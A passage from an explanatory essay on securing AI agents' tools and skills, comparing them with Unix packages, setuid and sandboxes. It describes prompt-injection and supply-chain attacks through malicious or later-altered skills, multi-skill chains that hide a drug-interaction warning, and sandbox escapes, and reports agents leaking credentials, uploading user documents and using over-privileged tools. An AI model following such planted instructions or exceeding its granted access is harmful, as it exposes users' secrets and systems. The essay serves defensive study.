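With this instruction, the share of tasks that produced a malicious copy fell to 1.8% or less in the main tests. The highest rate in any test was 6.7%, or one task out of 15. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The instruction also worked against several versions of the attack that the researchers had rewritten to get around it.

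However, this defense relies on the model to follow an instruction, and the researchers describe it as a soft control. The exact content of the instruction also matters. When they replaced it with a general warning to be careful, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the harmful code in about 30% of tasks. The researchers wrote the instruction with knowledge of their own attack, and they did not test an attacker who had obtained its full text and optimized the planted code against it.

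The second defense, which does not rely on the model's judgment, divides the library into two levels. The agent can search only the first, where every tool has a signature from a curator, a trusted person or organization that reviews tools. The agent's own tools go to the second level, a quarantine. The curator also logs each approved tool and its location, so a quarantined tool remains unavailable even if it is an exact copy of an approved one.

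The gate resembles the setuid bit in that the ability to write a file does not include the ability to approve it. Wu and colleagues prove that the agent will almost never retrieve a malicious tool it has written, whichever model it uses. The proof holds only if the agent cannot forge the curator's signature or persuade the curator to sign its tools, and if the text of quarantined tools cannot reach the model by another route, such as an error message or a summary of past work. The last condition is hard to meet for an agent that keeps notes on what it has done. Wu and colleagues did not test the gate in an experiment.

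Even if all the conditions hold, the gate only stops the infection from spreading. A malicious tool that the curator approved by mistake can still enter the agent's context, and the agent can copy it and run the copy once before the copy goes into quarantine.

The gate also stops an agent from ever retrieving its own tools, so the agent has to write each one again and is no longer self-tooling. The curator could review tools in quarantine and approve the good ones, but then the proof no longer applies, and safety depends on how often the curator makes a mistake. The detectors' results suggest that this review would be hard to automate. A human curator would have to keep up with an agent that may write a new tool for every task.

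### Fewer rights for new code

A curator's approval determines whether the agent can find a tool again, but it does not limit what the tool can do when it runs. Unix separates availability from privilege, since a program can be available to every user without having special rights.

Similarly, loading a skill in Zhang's Agent libOS does not grant the file, shell or other rights that its tools need. A tool that the agent writes during a task runs in a separate process and cannot directly reach the runtime's internal objects. It has to request every operation through a single call. The runtime checks the request's format and passes it to the same code that handles requests from built-in tools.

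This keeps a new tool from adding to the agent's rights. But if the agent may read a password file and use the network, the design does not by itself prevent copied password-stealing code from doing the same. Zhang also cautions that the limits on these tools are not a kernel-grade sandbox. For a new tool to run with fewer rights than the agent that wrote it, someone has to choose a smaller set for it.

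*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes one way to choose a skill's rights. The skill's author declares the rights it needs, a separate program checks the code against the declaration before installation, and a sandbox then checks each action. *SkillGuard* (2026) also gives each skill a list of permissions, modeled on the one in every Android app. If an agent writes the skill, though, it would also write the declaration. The program could confirm that the code matches the declaration, but somebody else would still have to decide whether the skill should have those rights.

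*SoK* (2026) asks whether each skill should run in its own sandbox, share one with the other skills in a session, or run in one chosen according to how much the operator trusts it. In a shared sandbox, a tool the agent has just written can access whatever the older tools can.

Wu and colleagues' precautions show how much can be achieved by limiting a tool's rights. To run their experiments safely, they put fake passwords and keys in place of the real ones that the agent's tools could reach, and they blocked the malicious code from contacting outside servers. The code ran in dozens of tasks and stole nothing of value. They did not present these precautions as a defense, and they assumed that an operator could not take away an agent's shell or file access without defeating its purpose. But even if the agent itself needs the user's passwords, few new tools do.

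Giving the domain-check tool fewer rights would not have helped. It compares two pieces of text, so it could return the wrong answer even in a sandbox with no file or network access. The agent would then use its own rights to act on that answer, just as Netscape's confined lookup helper could still give the browser a false address.

For such cases, Shao and colleagues suggest two checks. A program would scan each new tool for vulnerabilities before the agent stores it, and a second model would judge whether the tool is safe for the new task each time the agent reuses it. The check at reuse is more promising because it is clear only then what depends on the tool's answer. They have not tested either check.

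## Tools an agent installs from others

An agent can also install skills that strangers have written. Many come from marketplaces, public sites that list skills for download. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, has thousands. Unix users have similarly installed strangers' programs for decades, mostly through package managers such as apt.

### Packages and skills

On Debian, installing a package normally requires root, because its files go into directories that only root may change. The package usually comes from Debian's archive and has been prepared by a Debian developer. apt downloads it in an unprivileged process and compares its hash with a signed list. The package may contain scripts, which run as root during installation.

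Installing a skill can be as simple as copying a folder. Liu, Chen and colleagues write in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) that an installed skill typically gets the user's full rights with little scrutiny. The two marketplaces they studied listed skills from public GitHub repositories without vetting them.

| | Debian package | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to install it | An administrator | Any user, or an agent working for one |
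| Rights during installation | Root's, except for the download | The user's |
| What runs during installation | Any scripts in the package, as root | Usually nothing |
| What the installer checks | The file's hash, against a signed list | Depends on the marketplace and the agent |
| What determines its later behavior | The program's code and its input | The instructions, the model and the rest of the context |

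An attacker does not need root to steal a user's documents, passwords and keys, so a skill can be dangerous even though installing it, unlike installing a package, does not involve root.

The lack of install scripts also offers limited protection, because a skill's instructions can have the same effect. An agent that follows them may install an ordinary software package, and ramimac notes in *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* that the package's install scripts then run automatically with the user's rights. Of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub that *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined, 607 (86.3%) required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting a harmless-looking task.

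### Plain text with a user's rights

Liu and colleagues labeled 632 security problems in the malicious skills they found. Only 8.5% were in executable code, while 84.2% were in the file of written instructions. A scanner that examines only executable code would miss most of them.

The effect of the instructions also depends on the model that reads them. One model may follow an instruction to send a file to a server while another refuses, so even a reviewer who understands every sentence has to guess what the agent will do.

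A person reviewing a skill may not see all the text a model reads. Browsers don't display HTML comments, and some Unicode characters are invisible to people but readable by models. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes skills that exploit this difference.

A skill can make changes that remain after its folder is deleted. According to ramimac, it can write rules into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads in later sessions. It can also set up a command that runs before or after every tool call.

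### How many skills are malicious

The most carefully checked count comes from the audit by Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills from the two marketplaces in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

1. A program and a language model looked for suspicious patterns in the code and instructions, and flagged 4,287 skills.
2. The researchers ran each of these in a container for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys as bait. In 762 cases they recorded suspicious behavior.
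3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 separately and confirmed 157 as deliberately malicious.

That is about one skill in 630. A single attacker had published more than half of the 157. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

The true number of attacks was higher than the number confirmed. The researchers rechecked 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which suggests about 80 more among all the flagged skills. Another 93.2% had dormant triggers that did not activate within the 60 seconds. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that the first step had not flagged.

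*MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar rate in a larger collection, with 400 confirmed malicious skills among 150,108, or 0.27%. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, analyzed 35,878 submitted skills in 2026. People may submit a skill because they already suspect it, so the share of malicious skills among submissions may differ from the share in a marketplace.

These rates don't measure the chance that a user will install a malicious skill. *Technical Report* (2026), a scan of ClawHub that confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, counts copies of the same skill separately and notes that attackers often upload many at a time. Most copies may have far fewer users than one popular skill. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign on the marketplace skills.sh in which one family of cloned skills had over 1.7 million downloads. Zenity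 Labs, which discovered the campaign, stressed that this was not a count of victims.

The attackers in that campaign published harmless clones and added the malicious instructions only after the skills had become popular, so a check at publication would have found nothing wrong.

### An approved skill with a changing link

In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that an attacker does not have to change the skill. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill could then display the collection's roughly 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

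The skill referred the agent to a website for instructions on installing Stitch's software. AIR controlled the site, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the linked page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but it ran with whatever access the agent had.

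In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the public traces of the experiment and found the skill still available in September. It contains no malicious line. Its instructions are to treat the documentation as authoritative, install what is missing and not bother the user with technical details. Hoppe notes that a helpful author might write the same about any new software. Only the documentation address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where Google keeps the documentation for Stitch.

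The scanners and reviewers checked the skill's files as if that were the same as checking its instructions. Setuid programs can have a similar gap between checking a file name and opening the file. That gap lasts only microseconds, whereas AIR could wait until enough people had installed the skill.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a later report, says that the firm "seized control of over 26,000 agents" this way. The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed AIR's number. AIR has an interest in making the problem look large, because it runs a skill marketplace and, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, sells a firewall for agents. The method can be judged without the number, because anyone can see that the scanners examined only the submitted files.

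A page that a skill links to can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found 349 skills citing web addresses that the skills' authors had apparently meant only as examples. The addresses had begun redirecting some visitors to scams.

### A pinned version that the agents did not check

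Pinning is the usual protection against later changes. Git, the system most programmers use to store code, identifies each saved version by a 40-character fingerprint calculated from its contents. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin, a package that may bundle several skills with other software, and records its fingerprint. The agent is then supposed to install only that version.

In September 2026, AIR reported that four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the plugin version with the pinned fingerprint but never checked that they had received it. Git also lets people name versions, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that a name could look like the fingerprint. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the request return different code.

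The four agents used the fingerprint only as a name. They did not recalculate it for the code that arrived, which is the step that makes a fingerprint useful as a check.

The flaw was serious because it affected careful users. A company could review a plugin, pin the reviewed version and still run an attacker's code. If automatic updates were on, this could happen without anyone clicking anything. The marketplace could not fully fix the flaw because it was in the agent. However, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository, which is harder than publishing a new skill. AIR says it had earlier taken over the repositories behind 925 skills used by 134,000 agents, but these figures are also its own. Its figure of "millions of agents" affected by Plugin4Shell refers to vulnerable agents, not attacks.

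*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) lists which tools had fixes as of September 21. Claude Code was safe starting with version 2.1.179 and Codex starting with version 0.146.0. Copilot had no fix, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

Pinning would not have stopped the AIR skill from June even if every agent had enforced it. The skill's files never changed, so their fingerprint would have matched every time.

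### Skills that are harmful only together

Reviewing skills one at a time can also fail, even if no skill changes after its review. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that split one harmful goal across several skills, each of which looks reasonable alone.

Their main example is a set of three skills that review prescriptions for a doctor. The first gives less prominence to drugs the patient recently stopped taking. The second lowers the severity rating of interactions involving those drugs. The third leaves low-priority warnings out of the summary. A programmer could defend each choice, but together they remove a warning about a severe drug interaction before the doctor sees it.

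The researchers used language models to build such attacks from real ClawHub skills, and three people checked the results. The final set had 213 cases, averaging 3.25 skills each. The attacker in these cases controls all the modified skills, which is plausible because companies often install a whole suite from one developer.

The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across three agent systems and eight models, ranging from 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% for Qwen 3 72B. The researchers kept only cases that had already succeeded in a test, so these rates measure how well known attacks transfer between agents, not how often a new one would work. They also tested in sandboxes and do not know how often an attacker's skills end up installed together in practice.

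In cases with three skills, restoring any one of them to its original form cut the success rate to 13–18%, so the harm came mostly from the combination. Scanners approved the modified skills almost as often as the originals.

| Scanner | Originals approved | Modified skills approved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, one skill at a time | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Language model, one skill at a time | 91.3% | 86.6% |
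| Fixed rules, all the skills together | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Language model, all the skills together | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The first three rows are for Cisco's Skill-Scanner and the last is for a simple scanner the researchers built. Scanning all the skills together hardly helped. Four defenses that monitored the agent while it worked missed 88.5% of the attacks on average. The researchers did better with a scanner that had a model summarize each skill and then describe a situation in which the skills would cause harm together. This scanner reduced approvals by more than 30 percentage points when the skills formed a chain, but by less for other combinations.

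### Permissions for one skill at a time

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the problem as a theorem. It treats a skill as a set of capabilities and considers every order in which an agent could use some or all of them. If every sequence from two skills together is safe, then each skill is safe alone, since its sequences are among them. But two skills that are each safe alone can be unsafe together, because the agent can then use capabilities from both in one sequence.

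The number of extra sequences grows quickly. If no capability is repeated, a skill with three capabilities allows 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 sequences of one, two or three steps. Two such skills with no capability in common allow 1,956 sequences of up to six steps, and reviewing the skills separately covers only 30 of them. Most of the other 1,926 are probably harmless, but the separate reviews provide no evidence about them.

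This weakens per-skill permission lists like SkillGuard's. Suppose one skill is allowed to read private files and another to use the network, but neither is allowed to do both, so neither can leak a file alone. If both run in the same context, however, the model can read a file through the first and send its contents through the second. Together, the skills have a combination of rights that nobody approved.

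Unix programs can also combine their permissions, since one program can pass its output to another, but a conventional program passes on a secret only if it is programmed to. A model can connect skills without being programmed to, because the output of one skill becomes part of the model's input and can affect how it uses the next.

Narrower rights still help against some combined attacks. Three of the seven kinds of harm in the study by Zhu and colleagues involve reaching extra resources, leaking data or taking actions the user did not request. A sandbox can block those if its limits apply to the whole session. The other four concern the answer itself, such as a false result or a misleading recommendation. In the prescription example, every skill uses only the records it needs and produces only text, so the kernel has no forbidden operation to block.

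### What scanners catch

Scanners do find real malware. According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub began working with VirusTotal after early malicious campaigns, and the skills from those campaigns are now gone or marked as malicious. ClawHub announced a similar partnership with NVIDIA in June 2026. But *MalSkills* reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in ClawHub and two other marketplaces that already had security checks.

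One reason is that attackers can test their skills against scanners too. Three weeks before AIR published its results, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. The firm concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at their company, Workloft. It produced 276 serious findings, none of which pointed to anything malicious. Seven correctly identified risky settings or practices, and the other 269 were wrong. Some of those flagged skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against it. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes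 an earlier test at the same company, in which almost all of the 15 flagged skills were official plugins.

The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had made and planted, so it has some use. The test was small, though, and they ran only the scanner's fixed rules, without the optional language model.

Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose it catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless skills. At the rate Liu and colleagues found in their audit, 100,000 skills would include 160 malicious ones. The scanner would flag 157 of those and about 1,000 harmless skills, so about one flag in seven would be correct. *MalSkills* did far better, with 400 of its 620 flags correct, but nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

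*SkillScreen* (2026) sends skills with high scores to a person because a scanner cannot decide alone. This can work for a marketplace with paid reviewers, but a single user who receives 276 warnings will probably stop reading them, as Willison expected of users who had to approve every risky action.

A scanner is also third-party code. Alfred and Bob installed a pinned version of SkillSpector and applied least privilege by running it without passwords or network access, since it needed neither to read a folder of text.

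### Lessons from package managers

An unprivileged process can download skills just as it can packages, because downloading does not require the user's passwords or the agent's tools, whatever the skill contains. However, the downloader must not be trusted to report whether the file is genuine, as the 2019 flaw in apt showed.

Verified hashes are also useful for tools that agents install, and Plugin4Shell is a good argument for them. If the installer calculates the hash from the code it is about to install, the hash protects against changed files, but not against files that were malicious from the start or anything outside the files.

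The skill format has no install scripts, which package managers have come to treat as untrusted. This is an advantage only if something other than the model stops the agent from installing whatever a skill's instructions call a prerequisite. Otherwise, the fake prerequisites in *MalSkillBench* work just as an install script would.

Reviewing once, before installation, is the ordinary software practice that works least well for skills. When an agent follows a link in a skill, the page it reads becomes part of its instructions, but the reviewer has approved only the link. An ordinary program can also download material after review, but a reviewer can read the code to see whether the program will execute that material.

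The Hacker News recommends checking what a skill links to and repeating the check whenever anything changes. This would catch a careless attacker, but a website can show different pages to different visitors, as the scam sites in Ahmed's report did. A scanner may therefore receive the genuine documentation while the agent receives a different page.

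## Accounts, sandboxes and brokers around whole agents

An operator can rely less on reviewers' predictions of what a skill will do by limiting the whole agent from outside. The same limits then apply to skills the agent installed, tools it wrote earlier and commands it has just made up. The simplest way is to give the agent its own Unix account.

### An account for the agent

Suppose the user's UID is 1000 and the agent runs under UID 1001, which nothing else uses. The kernel treats the agent as a different user. If user 1000 has closed the home directory to other accounts, neither the agent nor the tools it runs can read the SSH keys, saved passwords or documents inside, even if nobody knew in advance which tools the agent would write.

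The user still has to share something with the agent, usually a project folder, and the agent can damage anything it may write there.

A separate UID doesn't restrict network access by itself, but on Linux an administrator can write firewall rules based on the sending process's UID. The rules can block account 1001 and let a proxy running under a third account, 1002, connect to the outside. The agent sends its requests to the proxy through a local socket, and the proxy forwards only those for approved addresses. If the proxy also ran as 1001, the same firewall rules would apply to both it and the agent, and the agent's tools might be able to take over the proxy through the debugging interface.

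The proxy can also act as a credential broker by storing a password or key and adding it to the agent's requests. The agent can then use the credential without seeing it, as OpenSSH's worker does with the server's private key. However, an attacker who takes over the agent can still make any request the broker accepts.

An agent with a separate account can still read any file that is open to everyone, exploit a kernel flaw, or run setuid programs if it lacks the no_new_privs flag. All its tools share one UID, so a malicious tool can read the notes and keys that other tools use. It may also be able to interfere with the runtime, which was fanf's objection to Postfix.

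Remote services control many of the rights that users care about. A mail service doesn't check the agent's local UID, so an agent with the user's mail password can do whatever the user can do there. Someone has to narrow those rights at the service or in the broker.

### Sandlock's fixed rules and its supervisor

Creating accounts and firewall rules requires root access, which many developers cannot freely use on their work machines. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a program that lets a Linux user without root access confine each command an agent runs. The program uses Landlock and seccomp, kernel features that let a process restrict itself.

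Before a command starts, Sandlock gives the kernel the rules that don't depend on what the command does, such as which directories it may read and which system calls it may never make. Other rules depend on a value that exists only at run time, such as the address a program wants to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox.

1. The command asks to connect to an address. The kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor.
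2. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory and checks the copy against a list.
3. If the list allows the address, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address and a duplicate of the command's socket.
4. The command receives the result. The kernel never carries out the original call.

An attacker can still change the address in memory after the second step, but nothing reads it again. This closes the race that defeated Systrace. The supervisor cannot start a new program on the command's behalf in the same way, so before allowing such a call it freezes every process that could alter the arguments. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call. Landlock handles file paths.

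The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command runs. An agent may need the network to install packages but not to run the tests afterwards, so the supervisor can withdraw network access when the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against treating a program's name as a boundary, because an attacker can rename the program.

Sandlock can run several commands in a chain, each with different rights, so the kernel enforces the split between reader and actor. For example, the stage that reads untrusted text might have no network access. Sandlock limits what each stage can reach but not what it writes to the next stage, so a compromised reader can still pass on false data.

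In Wang and Zheng's tests on a laptop-class processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, the usual software for running containers, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start and finish a trivial command. The database Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second inside Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

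The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it shows little about how much the supervisor slows programs down. When the supervisor had to handle every message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That is nearly three times as long, but still very short compared with an agent's call to its model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

Wang and Zheng also ran ten simple checks, such as reading a forbidden file and contacting an unlisted address, and all ten gave the right result. This shows that the rules work in ordinary cases, but nobody in the evaluation tried to break out. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel and the supervisor completely, and they recommend a virtual machine for hostile programs from many customers.

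Sandlock will not run on Linux kernels older than 6.12, so its users never get a weaker sandbox without knowing it. A program that followed Salaün's advice for Landlock would run on those kernels with weaker limits.

### Claude Code's sandbox and its exceptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox for the shell commands it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, these commands can by default write only in the current project folder but can read the whole computer except certain denied directories. The operating system enforces the limits, so they also cover any program that a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a local socket to a proxy outside the sandbox.

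The default restricts file reading less than a separate account would, but it restricts network access more. A malicious script may be able to read the user's private files, but it can't send them anywhere unless the proxy allows it.

The sandbox does not cover every part of Claude Code. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, so Anthropic warns that the Read tool may still be able to open a directory that the user has closed to sandboxed commands. Hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points in a session) and local MCP servers (separate programs that supply tools through a common protocol) have the user's full access. A skill can set up a hook, so an agent that installs a skill may also be adding commands that run with that access. Anthropic advises users who want to cover everything to run the whole Claude Code process inside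 a single outer sandbox.

For deployments that need more protection, Anthropic describes a credential broker like the one above. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar approach in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which instead gets a token that works for one session and that Anthropic can revoke separately.

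A security exercise in February 2026 showed why such limits should not depend on the model. A researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a harmless-looking request into Claude Code. The request mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defenses that look for a conflict with the user's wishes had no conflict to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials file or the outgoing connection would have worked regardless of who gave the instruction.

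A block can work as designed and still permit too much. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could contain an attacker's key for those servers. Claude followed the file's instructions and uploaded the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there. The new proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's token.

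OpenSSH's monitor avoids this problem by permitting particular operations instead of destinations. A broker can do the same if its designer knows which operations the agent needs.

### The agent as an operating system

Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems part by part, to find out which established defenses were missing.

| Part of the agent | Part of the operating system | How the agents differed |
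|---|---|---|
| Model | User | The model reads strangers' text all the time, and that text can direct it |
| Runtime | Kernel | The runtime often had no more privilege than the code it was supposed to control |
| Tools | System calls | Several tools could do the same job, and a skill could replace some of them |
| Skills | Programs | A skill described a goal, and the model chose the tool calls |
| Context | Memory | Tools that ran one after another shared a single context |

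They also compared the agent's files with disk storage, its messaging gateway with the network, and its timed tasks with the scheduler.

The comparison is most useful for the runtime. Deceiving a Unix user does not give an attacker control of the kernel, because the processor and the kernel's checks protect it from that user's programs. Pirch and colleagues want a runtime to likewise stay secure when an attacker completely controls the model. A runtime cannot do this if the model can use a tool to edit it.

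It is less useful for memory. Two Unix programs in a chain share only what one sends to the other, but an agent puts each tool's output into a context that affects all its later calls. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, but none of the agents they studied did so.

Tools are also easier to replace than system calls. A Unix program cannot normally change what the kernel does when the program opens a file. But if an agent finds its tools through a search path, a malicious skill can change the path so that a trusted name runs different code. A skill might also overwrite a helper script or register its own version of a tool. When the agent calls the tool, it runs the replacement with its own rights. Bishop had warned about the same substitution in setuid programs.

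Pirch and colleagues recommend that the runtime fix its list of tools, record where each tool came from and check the arguments of every call. A fixed list would stop the substitution, but it would also stop an agent from adding its own tools. An agent that makes its own tools would need to be able to add new names to the list without changing what the existing names refer to.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

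Pirch and colleagues tested the defenses by trying 16 attack scenarios on OpenClaw and three related agents. IronClaw is a rewrite whose main goal is security. Nanobot keeps its core loop below 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls. The attacker was either someone whose messages the agent already accepted or someone who had written a skill.

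The researchers restored each agent's virtual machine to a clean copy before every test. They used kernel-level monitoring to detect file changes and network connections, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's report of what it had done. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials.

The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent. Some attacks didn't apply, for example because the agent lacked the feature under attack.

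| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tool calls | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the host and the agent's own files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside contact | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
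| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but four scenarios did not apply to IronClaw, compared with one for Nanobot. IronClaw's result therefore owes more to missing features. Leaving out a feature is a defense, as Bernstein argued, but it helps only users who don't need that feature.

The totals also count any attack that succeeded at least once in three trials, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed. An attack that works one time in five has a 49% chance of being counted.

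Sandboxes made the clearest difference. OpenClaw did not use one by default, and all five attacks on the host and the agent's own files succeeded. Nanobot, with its optional sandbox switched on, stopped all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four. According to Pirch and colleagues, small mistakes exposed IronClaw's configuration and NemoClaw's standing instructions.

A configuration mistake can also remove a boundary entirely. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reported that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated security tests to the internet, and that the company's models had broken into real systems.

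All four agents failed in two scenarios. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user got the agent to reveal it. In the other, the attacker had the agent send a message to a third person. NemoClaw's network filter blocked a visit to an arbitrary web address but not the message, presumably because the agent needed the messaging service for its normal work. Approving Anthropic's servers had caused a similar problem for Cowork.

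Running each agent under its own account would not have prevented the theft between users, because one agent served both users with the same rights. qmail handled a comparable problem by starting a separate process under each recipient's UID. Pirch and colleagues similarly suggest that the runtime keep a separate session and workspace for each person.

Most of the tests used the open model Qwen3.5. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, while the number that succeeded against IronClaw fell only from seven to six. GPT-5.5 declined many actions that OpenClaw's runtime would have permitted, so OpenClaw's safety depended heavily on the choice of model. To save money, the researchers did not adapt the failed attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker might do better.

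Pirch and colleagues argue that known techniques would fix many of the flaws, and that combining the defenses different agents already have would help even without new research. Their results partly support this, since ten of the 16 attacks failed against at least one agent. But the other six succeeded against every agent they applied to, including the two that worked on all four. The researchers also consider some abilities insecure by design, because current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. They therefore want separate contexts and protected logs as well as sandboxes for tools.

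### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven ways to get past the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file in the project folder, as the rules allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on the file, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

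Software projects contain many files that determine what other programs run. When an editor opens a project folder, it may read the project's settings, look for the right version of Python or start a task automatically. These programs run with the user's rights, and their designers assumed that a person had written the files. The designers of the sandboxes assumed that an agent confined to the folder could not affect anything outside it. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent choose what runs outside the sandbox.

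The project folder had become an unintended channel between an unprivileged worker and privileged programs. apt's parent process trusted its download process in a similar way. Giving the agent a separate Unix account would not close this channel, because a user who opens the agent's project in an ordinary editor may run the agent's code under their own account, UID 1000.

Anthropic had received reports of a related mistake in Claude Code. The program read a project folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain a command to run at startup. A stranger's project could therefore run a command before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic changed the program to ask before reading the settings.

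Cohen and colleagues also found older kinds of error. One sandbox allowed everything its designers had not thought to forbid, the opposite of fail-safe defaults. Codex approved a command because its name suggested it only read data, though its arguments could make it do more. Three of the tools also let the agent contact Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and could act there for the agent, making it a confused deputy on the user's own machine.

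The companies fixed five of the seven problems. Google lowered its rating of the other two, both in Antigravity, because it considered them difficult to exploit. The researchers' company, Pillar Security, sells a product that monitors this kind of activity, but the fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

Cohen and colleagues recommend running such helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and asking the user before an agent changes a file that can start a program. The first measure suits self-tooling agents better, because they routinely write files that run, and the second would constantly interrupt the user with questions.

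### Choosing the rights

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, a problem called approval fatigue that Willison had predicted in 2023. Users approved about 93% of the requests, though that figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, because most commands inside it no longer needed approval.

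Letting the agent choose its own rights is a poor alternative. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent tasks that needed only its tools for reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, it instead used the shell, which can do far more. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a larger test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

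One reason may be that the model is rarely shown how much authority a tool needs. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to summarize the open issues in one GitHub project. Two read-only tools would be enough, but a common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and covers every project the user can access. A narrower token would be safer, but it could stop the assistant from repairing the code if the user asked for that next.

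Their proposal, elastic least privilege, starts the agent with a small set of rights and lets it borrow more for a limited time. An issuer outside the model grants the rights and charges for them by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. When the budget runs out, the issuer takes back everything borrowed. The charge per minute is

ρ = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed right, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps asking for more. The factor s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change things. It is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses any request that would complete the combination, whatever the budget. Giving back a right does not reset s, because what the agent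 has read stays in its context.

Suppose an agent has to repair a public project, and its session already includes untrusted text from public issues. The charge for read access to the code is 1.5 units per minute. The agent reads for six minutes and then borrows write access too, which raises the total charge to about 14 units per minute. It finishes six minutes later and returns both rights, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The agent sees these charges before it chooses, so it has a reason to request less access.

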